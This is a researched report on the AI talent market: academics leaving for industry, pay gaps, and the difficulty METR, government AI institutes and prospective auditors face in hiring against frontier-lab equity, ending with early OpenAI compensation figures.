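Over the past two decades, AI researchers in the United States have moved steadily from universities to companies, and young researchers have been the most likely to leave. The whole field has grown, so universities have not emptied, and since 2022 a larger share of new PhDs has taken academic jobs. Pay is almost certainly one reason researchers leave, but no study has separated its effect from that of everything else companies offer.

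### How many have left?

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data. It matched academic authors to US Census records of jobs and earnings, and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019.

The number of AI researchers at universities probably still grew. The study counts about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and about 18,000 in 2011–2021. If those were 48% and 68% of the total, universities had about 8,100 in the first period and 8,500 in the second. The actual growth was probably larger, since industry's share would have averaged more than 48% in the first period and less than 68% in the second.

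In the early 2020s, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, up from 2.2% around 2010. At the newer rate, a department would lose 29% of its AI researchers in ten years, compared with 20% at the older rate. Among researchers under 40, the rate reached 6.6% in 2021.

The study's exit rates are a poor guide to how many professors have gone to companies. Anyone who has published a paper counts as a researcher, so a doctoral student who graduates and joins Google can count as leaving academia. The study's "industry" category also covers every employer outside higher education, including nonprofits and government.

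The main source on professors leaving is a fairly old study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, they found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found startups. That is an average of 14 a year.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked career moves through the affiliations listed on 786,118 papers by 60,701 researchers from 2000 to 2020, and found that 8% of the researchers had switched to industry. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses people who stop publishing when they join a company.

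*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), which Jurowetzki and Hain also worked on, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Sanders and Schneier's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (2026) cites its estimate that researchers about five years into their careers with some of the most cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio comes from a statistical model and compares two very different groups. For example, if one in 2,000 of those veterans left each year, one in 20 of the highly cited younger researchers would.

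### Where new PhDs go

Writing in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's growing dominance of AI research. Today in the Markets' *Risk of 'industrial capture' looms over AI revolution* describes this trend as private companies entrenching their power. ifanr's 2026 Chinese-language article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has sped up science and is also hollowing out universities") reports that academic labs built about 65% of large machine learning models on their own in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. By 2025 industry produced over 90% of notable models, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

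Industry's share of new PhDs has shown a different trend. The table uses figures for the United States and Canada from Stanford's annual AI Index. The 2011 and 2022 figures come from ifanr, and the 2024 figures come from Stanford HAI, which publishes the index.

| Year | New AI PhDs going to industry | Going to academia |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 2022 | 70.7% | 20% |
| 2024 | 62.75% | 31.59% |

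Boston's *AI in Academia* gives industry's share in 2022 as 77%, so the index has probably revised its data. The share had fallen by 2024 on either figure.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the number of new AI PhDs rose 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that all of the growth went to academia. It also says that the share going to industry stayed flat, but the figures fit only if the number did. The share fell from 77% to 62.75%, which roughly offsets the 22% rise in new PhDs. The number taking academic jobs must have roughly doubled.

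So academia recovered some ground while frontier labs were raising pay very quickly. One explanation is that the labs make their huge offers to so few people that they hardly affect an ordinary graduate. Another is that many of the academic jobs were temporary research posts, which people can take while they wait for something better. The figures also stop before Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign.

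A longer series shows a steadier decline. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer science researchers from many countries. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, around 61% were working in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. The share joining one of six big technology companies rose from 5% to 11%, which accounts for less than half of the fall.

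### What universities pay

Akcigit and colleagues also measured earnings. The table shows what a researcher needed to earn to be in the top 1% of each group, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

This gap grew by about 400% in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields. The industry figures include vested shares and exercised options, but not unexercised options or any later rise in the value of stock.

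Average academic earnings in AI rose from $73,000 to $87,000 over the same 20 years, a fall of 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing number of doctoral students and adjunct teachers in the data, so it does not show that universities cut professors' pay. Official statistics show that faculty salaries across all subjects barely changed after inflation.

Students face the widest gap in relative terms. Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a press report that computer science doctoral students at Harvard receive $4,205 a month, while company salaries can easily start at $1 million, which would be about 20 times the annual stipend.

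### Is pay the reason they leave?

Pay at the top of the industry and departures from universities both rose during the 2010s. Pay may have driven the departures, but companies were also buying far more computing power than universities could afford, and the timing fits either explanation about equally well. After 2017, young researchers' moves to large, established companies rose by 46%, while their moves to other employers stayed flat. This also fits either explanation, because the large companies had more money and more computers.

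Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those who had left for industry earned 63% more. Among scientists in general, the equivalent gain was 23%. The comparison doesn't show whether the people who left would have stayed for the same money. It does suggest that the typical researcher who left before 2022 earned far less than frontier labs pay.

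Miserocchi and colleagues use a cleverer design, although it doesn't involve pay data. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, publishes referees' reports on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Near the cutoff, acceptance is partly luck. The study covers about 18,000 people who first submitted papers between 2017 and 2020. It compares accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar ratings, backgrounds and job histories.

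Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six big companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Acceptance makes researchers more visible to employers, but it probably doesn't change how much they care about money or teaching. This suggests that many were already willing to leave and stayed because nobody had made them a good enough offer. However, company offers combine pay with computing power, data and colleagues, and the study doesn't show which of these persuaded people.

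Acceptance led to more jobs at the big companies for male students, but more tenure-track jobs for female students. This difference is hard to explain by pay alone, unless companies made women fewer or worse offers.

The older studies provide less evidence about causes. Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the possible reasons for leaving because they had no salary data. Gofman and Jin mainly studied what happened after professors left. Nearly 30% of the departing professors in their study founded companies, so no employer had outbid the university for them. Isolating the effect of pay would require records of the offers researchers turned down as well as the ones they took.

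### The departures of 2026

Recent accounts suggest that professors are leaving universities faster, though nobody has published a proper count. In July 2026 The Information reported a wave of departures to leading AI labs. Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta that month, Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had joined Google DeepMind in March while on leave. These names come from Zhang's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of the report, in which Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that faculty departures rose sharply in 2026.

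The labs have also been hiring outside computer science. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Google hired the economist Alexander Imas, and Anthropic hired the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. Tiku lists better pay and possible stock options among the attractions, along with data, computing power and the chance to work on an urgent problem.

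Jones teaches at Stanford's business school, where his colleague Andrew Hall is also away this year. The school's dean, Sarah Soule, worries about losing faculty to labs that have computing power, data and the prospect of a lucrative stock listing (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to ifanr. That would be nearly six years of departures at the pace Gofman and Jin measured, but the comparison is loose because the 80 could have joined at any time and from any discipline.

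### Do people on leave come back?

Tsimerman, Imas, Jones and Korinek are all on leave from their universities, so in principle they could all return. If many do, universities will lose less than a list of departures suggests, and may even benefit. Gonzalez describes an ideal cycle in which professors go into industry, learn things they could not learn on campus and bring them back to their students.

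A leave of absence makes a lab's offer safer for a professor to accept, but she becomes less likely to return as the lab does better. Suppose a tenured professor takes a year's leave and receives $4 million of stock that vests over four years. If the shares collapse, she can go back to her old job. If they hold their value, she earns $1 million of stock in the first year but gives up the other $3 million by returning on time. If they double, she gives up $6 million.

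There is little evidence on how many researchers return to universities from industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of researchers who moved to industry stayed there over the next five years, so at most about 30% went back in that time. Their sample includes new graduates, who had no academic post waiting for them, so professors on leave might return more often. Jurowetzki and colleagues also noted a real flow from industry to academia. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay there, because they would lose computing power by returning.

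Universities and companies can also share researchers through joint appointments, in which a professor keeps a university post while working for a company that can pay part of her income. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group often allowed this before ChatGPT's release. Some professors see no change since then, but Bari, of New York University, thinks these arrangements have become less common as competition for talent has intensified.

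Census records show that second jobs became somewhat more common before then. The average share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of their earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The true numbers are higher because the records miss consulting fees. Even so, few academics seem to have closed much of the pay gap this way.

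Money from companies can also affect researchers who stay at universities. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea that they might work for Anthropic one day. He thinks such hopes can narrow what academics study and the policies they recommend. Casper has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company.

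### What happens to the research

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after the move, they wrote about 64% fewer papers and received 530% more patents than people who had moved between universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found that after five years, people who joined the six big companies published 57% less overall and 46% less in AI than people who took tenure-track jobs.

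Miserocchi and colleagues estimate from this that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from public research, along with 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. For scale, the AI conference NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025. The estimate could be too high or too low, because people who joined companies had been publishing more and more before they moved, and we don't know whether this would have continued. If they were writing extra papers to get hired, the estimate is too high.

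It is less clear that the remaining papers are worse. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that the novelty and impact of researchers' work tended to fall after they moved to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined the big companies produced more highly cited AI papers, but fewer in the rest of computer science. The two studies use different measures and samples, but both are consistent with companies directing people toward a narrower set of problems.

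Departures also affect students, which companies have no reason to consider when they hire professors. An earlier version of Gofman and Jin's study, summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), covered 3,000 alumni, 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 AI startups. After AI professors left a university, its graduates founded fewer and weaker AI startups, which had more trouble raising early funding. Gofman and Jin interpret this effect as causal and conclude that teaching is an important way for new technology to spread.

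Universities do well on some measures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* ranks Google as the top institution for elite AI researchers in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. The ranking is based on who writes NeurIPS papers, so a lab that publishes less of its work will drop even if it loses no researchers. But it shows that a strong university can gather many capable AI researchers, at least outside the United States.

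### Does very high pay harm science?

Sanders and Schneier fear that academia will lose people who do curiosity-driven work and independent criticism. They argue that technology companies pay a few people enormous sums because they believe in the lone genius, whereas important discoveries mostly come from teams. The studies they cite show that papers by larger groups have more impact and that Nobel laureates have been publishing with larger teams. They think the money would do more good in institutions that outlast any one person.

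The evidence about teams doesn't settle whether the pay is wasted, because a large team can still depend on one or two members, and a famous scientist may attract the rest of it. Being a good institution evidently isn't enough to keep researchers, either. One example given with that evidence is Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the structure of proteins. According to ifanr, Google has since reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors, nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left the company, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, has gone to Anthropic.

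Their worry about losing independent research has better support, because publishing falls sharply after a move. A common reply is that high pay also attracts students, some of whom will become professors. The 22% rise in new PhDs fits this, but most people who finished in 2024 started around 2018 or 2019, well before the largest offers. Students attracted by those offers will not graduate for several years, and some may skip the doctorate or quit it if a lab will hire them without one.

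Sanders and Schneier want universities to avoid a bidding war and instead raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limit raises for prominent professors, and compete on intellectual freedom and public purpose. But as the Roy model predicts, flatter pay would give a university's most able researchers more reason to leave.

However, young researchers leave most often, and raising their pay costs much less. The $620,000 annual gap between the nonprofit's and the lab's offers in the earlier example would give 24 doctoral students raises of $25,000 each, about half of a Harvard stipend. That might keep several students who are choosing between a doctorate and an ordinary software job, and universities need far more of these students than they need stars. It would not keep a student who has a $1 million offer.

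*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research, checking whether results can be reproduced and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Some academics prefer that role, including those who explain their decision in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026). The role requires fewer people who can train the largest models, but it still requires people who understand those models well enough to find their faults, and frontier labs want to hire them too.

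## What do nonprofits and government institutes pay, and can they fill their posts?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, advertises salaries of up to $578,583 and still can't hire as many people as it wants. Government institutes pay much less. In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale tops out below the minimum salary in METR's recent advertisements for researchers. METR's leaders blame a shortage of skilled people. They are probably right in part, but many of the people they want work at labs that pay in stock, so it is hard to tell whether too few people have the skills or too few of those who do are willing to give up equity.

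### METR's salaries

In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. By June 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) listed a range of $285,548 to $503,116 for a research post. The maximum rose by 38% and the minimum by 81%, perhaps partly because METR had stopped advertising for junior people.

In March 2026, METR said it was open to paying "much higher" than its stated range for exceptional researchers. Its highest advertised range is for *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, a role investigating incidents inside frontier labs. The job requires experience of serious break-ins, detailed knowledge of cloud systems and an understanding of how large language models work. Few people have all three, and the minimum salary of $402,048 is 41% above the minimum for METR's research staff.

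METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs." An older listing in the job feed of METR (2026) made a similar comparison with Bay Area technology jobs, "excluding equity." The claim about AI labs is plausible for early-career staff, since many OpenAI salaries start a little above $200,000, but less so for senior staff, since even average wages at OpenAI's British subsidiary are well above METR's maximum.

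The larger difference is the stock. Suppose METR and a frontier lab both offer a researcher $400,000 in cash, and the lab adds $500,000 to $1 million of stock a year, the range venture capitalist Tim Tully estimates. If she chooses METR, she gives up 56% to 71% of the lab's package. METR also matches retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary, gives new parents 21 weeks of leave and serves lunch and dinner, but frontier labs have generous benefits too.

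METR has an advantage in hiring foreign researchers. The United States limits the number of new H-1B work visas for companies each year and awards them by lottery. Nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the limit, so METR can usually sponsor a researcher at any time. If she later wants to move to a frontier lab, the lab may have to enter her in the lottery, which makes her harder to hire away.

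Other nonprofits pay far less than METR. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent post as *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* at £96,000 to £115,000. Average wages at OpenAI's British subsidiary are about seven times the top of that range, not counting any stock.

### Government pay scales

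The UK's AI Security Institute pays more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. This combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which at senior levels was about as large as the salary. The allowance lets the institute pay a machine learning engineer roughly twice what other officials of the same grade earn. Even so, the average wage of OpenAI's British staff was more than five times the institute's maximum. With share awards and other costs included, OpenAI spent an average of sixteen times that maximum on each of them.

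The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Federal law caps ordinary salaries there at just under $200,000. An agency can seek approval to pay up to about $250,000 for a post it considers critical. It can also offer recruitment bonuses, but a separate cap limits most employees' total pay to about $250,000 a year. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip some of the usual steps in ranking applicants, which speeds up hiring but doesn't raise pay.

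The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission and uses its pay grades. Permanent officials enter through competitive examinations that can take a year or more. The office can hire specialists sooner as contract agents, whose pay depends on a published table of grades and experience. Most contract agents at the Commission can stay for no more than six years. Managers cannot offer a talent allowance like the British one.

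| Employer and post | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research scientist | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, research engineer | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, senior researcher | November 2025 | $257,795–$450,885 |
| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $285,548–$428,581 |
| METR, research staff | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR, cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |
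| The Alan Turing Institute, language model scientist | October 2026 | £96,000–£115,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| US federal government, ordinary maximum | 2026 | just under $200,000 |

The METR and Turing figures are salaries, while the AI Security Institute's include the allowance. Counting pensions would narrow the gap somewhat, because British civil servants get unusually generous ones.

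### Why has METR grown slowly?

METR had about 20 staff in late 2024, when it advertised for a *Technical Recruiter*, about 30 in July 2025, when it advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer*, and 35 by August 2026. It therefore added about ten people in roughly the first eight months and only five in the next thirteen, although it raised salaries throughout. These are net figures, so METR may have hired more people and lost some.

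Barnes says she would like METR to be several times larger, and that it can raise the money but the supply of people limits it. Her comments come from a Business Insider report that 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, says the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. He would like the whole field to be ten times larger.

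Barnes may mean that money doesn't limit METR's hiring at its current salaries. If all 35 staff earned $394,000, the midpoint of the research range, the payroll would be about $13.8 million a year. Paying each of them another $1 million a year to make up for the lack of stock would raise it to $48.8 million. Limiting the extra pay to new recruits would be hard, since their colleagues would notice. METR could therefore have enough money to hire at $394,000 but far too little to test how many people it could recruit at $1.4 million.

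Some METR posts also don't require rare skills. The *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* post, which pays up to $503,000, requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, with research judgment only a bonus. The cloud infrastructure post requires eight years of professional experience, but familiarity with AI safety is optional. Many thousands of engineers meet these written requirements. If METR struggles to fill such posts, very selective hiring, the Berkeley location or the lack of stock is a more likely reason than a shortage of people who can do the work.

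METR spent months looking for a director of operations, who would manage about five people in areas such as law, finance and recruiting. It advertised the post in August 2025, and the advertisement was still on a job board the next April. In March, METR was offering $10,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, according to its *Director of Operations* (2026). This is only one post, and job boards can be slow to remove old advertisements, but it suggests that METR has trouble hiring operations staff as well as AI researchers.

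METR's hiring process is demanding, though probably less so than it used to be. Candidates may face a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial. An older listing in its job feed gave one to four weeks as the ideal length for a trial, which would rule out many people who already had a job.

### Auditors for frontier labs

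Demand for people like METR's staff is about to grow because lawmakers want outsiders to audit frontier labs. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first law requiring these audits, which will check whether companies keep their own safety promises. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the statute relies on a profession that doesn't exist.

A Massachusetts bill would require much more work, combining a yearly audit of each company's compliance with an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin (2026) says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that the AI world is "a very small one" and that few people can answer both technical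 questions and related ones about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask," though not an impossible one.

When AVERI launched in January, Fortune (2026) also discussed the difficulty of finding enough qualified auditors. It noted that the EU's code of practice already calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, so European and American auditors may soon compete for the same people.

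A few hundred trained auditors might be plenty, a small number by the standards of other professions, but the field is starting with a few dozen. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and Irwin reports that the team has six members. Teams of that size at five frontier labs would require 30 people, nearly all of METR's staff in August. METR acknowledges in its own advertisement that its evaluations are not yet fast, reliable or numerous enough to have a fixed place in regulation.

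Training auditors will take time, partly because the methods go out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete, which has doubled about every seven months over the past six years. At that rate, it grows about elevenfold during a two-year training course. Models have almost outgrown the tasks METR uses for this measure, and METR expects to start using a replacement within 18 months. An auditor who learned only the current tests would soon need retraining.

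Software may reduce the number of people needed. The incidents METR investigates can involve tens of thousands of actions by AI agents, too many to review by hand, so its cyberforensics staff will build tools that use language models to sort the records and flag deception.

### Why auditors can't keep lab stock

Equity also complicates recruiting for auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but most people with direct experience of how a frontier lab works have been paid in its stock.

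Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for an auditor in December 2026 with 100,000 vested shares. After selling the permitted 10% on the first day of trading, she has 90,000 left, worth $7.9 million at $88 each. If the lock-up prevents her from selling the rest until the following year, she can't audit Anthropic until then. She could audit OpenAI meanwhile, but she would own millions of dollars of its competitor's stock. When she sells, she gives up any later rise in the price. A researcher who joined a university instead could keep the shares.

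The rule doesn't prevent auditors from having their own equity. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a listed consulting company that can pay its staff in shares. If the law required audits, an independent auditing company would have steady revenue, and its stock options might be worth something. The danger is that it would also want to please the labs that hired it. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing money from frontier labs and their employees, though it accepts free computing power from the labs.

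Strict rules against personal ties to AI labs would also shrink the pool of recruits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and too many personal connections to the people it assesses. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Applying that standard to AI would make audits more credible, but it would disqualify some of the best candidates, because only a few hundred people know how to do the work and many of them live in the Bay Area.

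### Who moves, and in which direction?

METR can recruit from frontier labs even though it offers no stock. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join it in late August 2026, about twelve weeks before Anthropic's listing. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives reasons unrelated to pay: competition pushes every lab to neglect safety, and the public can't see what the labs are doing.

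Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at around the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). The two departures in a month attracted news coverage partly because such moves are uncommon. Both people moved from one kind of safety work to another, and METR gained its researcher from Anthropic, so the total number of people working on safety stayed the same.

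Others leave charitable organizations for AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a large charitable funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Someone who studies AI risk can now do similar work at a nonprofit or a frontier lab.

### Hiring and turnover in government

Governments have also attracted well-known people from frontier labs. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. In 2024 the US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, as its head of AI safety. All three had spent several years at labs that pay very well, which may have made them more willing to accept a government salary. Their senior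 posts also offered direct access to ministers and officials, while most technical staff at these institutes have much less influence.

The AI Security Institute listed eight jobs in October 2026. At least four of these, including one for research director, were "expressions of interest," which let people register for possible future work. The list doesn't suggest that the institute had dozens of posts it couldn't fill, but it doesn't show that hiring was easy either. An institute with a fixed budget can advertise only the posts it has money for, and one that expects few good applicants for a senior post might well start by asking who is interested.

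The institute's leadership has changed too. Leung became its vice-chair in September 2026 and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung stayed, so this looks more like a reorganization than a wave of departures.

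The UK AI Security Institute's purpose could still change. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A researcher who joined to study models might not want to spend her time enforcing rules, while another might find the work more worthwhile if the institute could enforce its findings.

The US institute has been through much more upheaval. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In the following weeks the administration dismissed probationary employees across the federal government, who were usually in their first year or two in a post and had few protections. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were recent recruits. In June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and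 gave it a mission that put more weight on competitiveness and national security.

A candidate comparing offers should account for the risk that a new administration will eliminate a federal job or change it into something she dislikes. If the job pays $190,000, she values its mission at another $400,000 a year, and she puts that risk at one in four, she should count the mission as worth only $300,000. A lab employee also risks dismissal, but will usually have earned stock in the meantime.

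The European AI Office has been more stable and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them are lawyers, economists and policy officials, who don't compete for research jobs at frontier labs. The office can buy in technical help, some of it from METR, which is also a partner of the UK institute. These arrangements let governments use specialists they couldn't pay as staff, but they draw on the same few dozen people.

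### Secondments and fixed terms

A secondment lends an employee to another organization for a set period. The employer keeps the employee's job open and often continues to pay their salary, and the host may repay some or all of the cost. A government institute can use secondments to bring in people who earn more than its pay scale allows.

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits for up to two years, extendable to four. Borrowed employees can keep their regular salaries, even if these exceed the federal maximum. A professor earning $300,000 could therefore work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation without a pay cut, and the center and the university would agree on how to split the cost.

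Secondments work best for people who face the smallest pay gap. The law doesn't cover ordinary companies, so a frontier lab can't lend its researchers this way. Even where the rules allow it, an institute that tests frontier models would have good reason to refuse. A researcher on loan from OpenAI would still be earning OpenAI stock while she assessed its models or those of its competitors, and she would expect to go back.

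The European Commission has a similar system for national experts. Their own employers, mostly governments, keep paying them, while the Commission adds a daily allowance. The AI Office could use this system to borrow an expert from a national cybersecurity agency, though the agency would then be short of one.

Under a fixed-term contract, by contrast, the employee leaves her old job, but a low salary can still be easier to accept because she knows when it will end. In the earlier example, the lab offer was worth $1.07 million a year after discounts, so two years at $200,000 would mean giving up $1.74 million. A researcher whose stock has already vested might be able to afford that once but might never agree to it permanently.

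Short terms mean the institute has to recruit more often and gets less work from each hire. If 100 people each stay for two years, it has to replace 50 of them every year, compared with about 17 if they stay for six. If a new employee takes six months to get security clearance and learn the work, a two-year term leaves only 18 months in which she is fully productive. She also leaves knowing how the government tests models, and her next employer is most likely to be a frontier lab.

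### Is the problem pay, skill or slow hiring?

Pay is a problem for governments. The US maximum is about $90,000 below the minimum for METR's research post, and METR pays less than frontier labs. No plausible change to the hiring process would close that gap. Government institutes have still recruited some excellent people, but they depend on recruits willing to give up most of their income and will have trouble replacing them when they leave.

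The evidence about METR is harder to interpret. Its salaries rose while its growth slowed, which fits a shortage of skilled people and a widening pay gap equally well. The value of OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock rose far more than METR's salaries over the same period, so a $503,000 salary in 2026 might be less attractive next to a frontier lab's offer than $365,000 was in 2024.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more lab employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, even though METR pays similar salaries with no stock. He said the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, people with the necessary skills already exist but are waiting until independent evaluation has a secure role, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of skilled people at any salary. Regulation might attract them without higher pay, because evaluators' findings would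 matter more.

METR could help settle the question by publishing how many candidates decline its offers and what they do instead. If it makes 20 offers a year and 15 candidates choose frontier labs, higher salaries would probably help it hire. If it makes only six offers and five candidates accept, it needs to find or train more candidates, and higher salaries would mostly benefit its existing staff.

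Irwin reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would build up independent auditors gradually and have the government do some of the auditing in the meantime. Without new exemptions from the federal pay scale, the government would have to pay its auditors less than half of METR's top salary.

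## Have organizations without equity managed to staff large-model training?

Organizations without equity have hired people who can train large models but have had trouble keeping them. OpenAI built some of the most advanced models of its time as a nonprofit, then created a company that could raise billions of dollars for computers and give staff a financial stake. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, trained a respected series of open models before Microsoft hired the core of the team in 2026. Two Swiss universities trained a large model with staff on public salaries. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, is newer and much smaller.

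### OpenAI's first offers

Many early emails between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with others, became public when Musk later sued OpenAI. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. The Verge Today (2024) reports that Altman then proposed a nonprofit whose staff would still get "startup-like compensation," and that he thought many of the top 50 researchers might join.

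The nonprofit had no stock, so its founders offered stock in other companies. In November 2015, according to Business Insider, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to give founding members a base salary of $175,000 and a stake in each batch of startups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman ran. Musk objected that this would confuse their incentives. For example, a researcher could get rich from a food delivery startup even if OpenAI achieved nothing.

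By February 2016 Brockman was offering new recruits $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Few nonprofits have founders who can offer stock like this.

On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to its recruits. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would be a 57% to 114% raise on a $175,000 salary. Most of the recruits still joined. Wired reported in 2016 that nine of the first ten researchers Brockman approached had accepted.

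### What OpenAI paid, and who stayed

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to disclose what it paid its top staff. The table shows when six of them left and their total pay in 2016, which comes from a tax filing that Siviq reproduced.

| Name | Pay in 2016 | Left OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,912,282 | 2024 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $819,862 | 2017, for Google |
| Pieter Abbeel | $429,360 | 2017, to found a robotics company |
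| John Schulman | $280,596 | 2024, for Anthropic |
| Diederik Kingma | $182,433 | 2018, for Google |
| Greg Brockman | $180,801 | Stayed through the move to equity |

Sutskever's base salary was $900,000, and most of the rest of his pay was probably a signing bonus. Goodfellow joined in March, so his total covers less than a year. The three best-paid people received 45% of what OpenAI spent on pay. The other 49 employees cost about $79,000 on average, though many of them worked for only part of the year.

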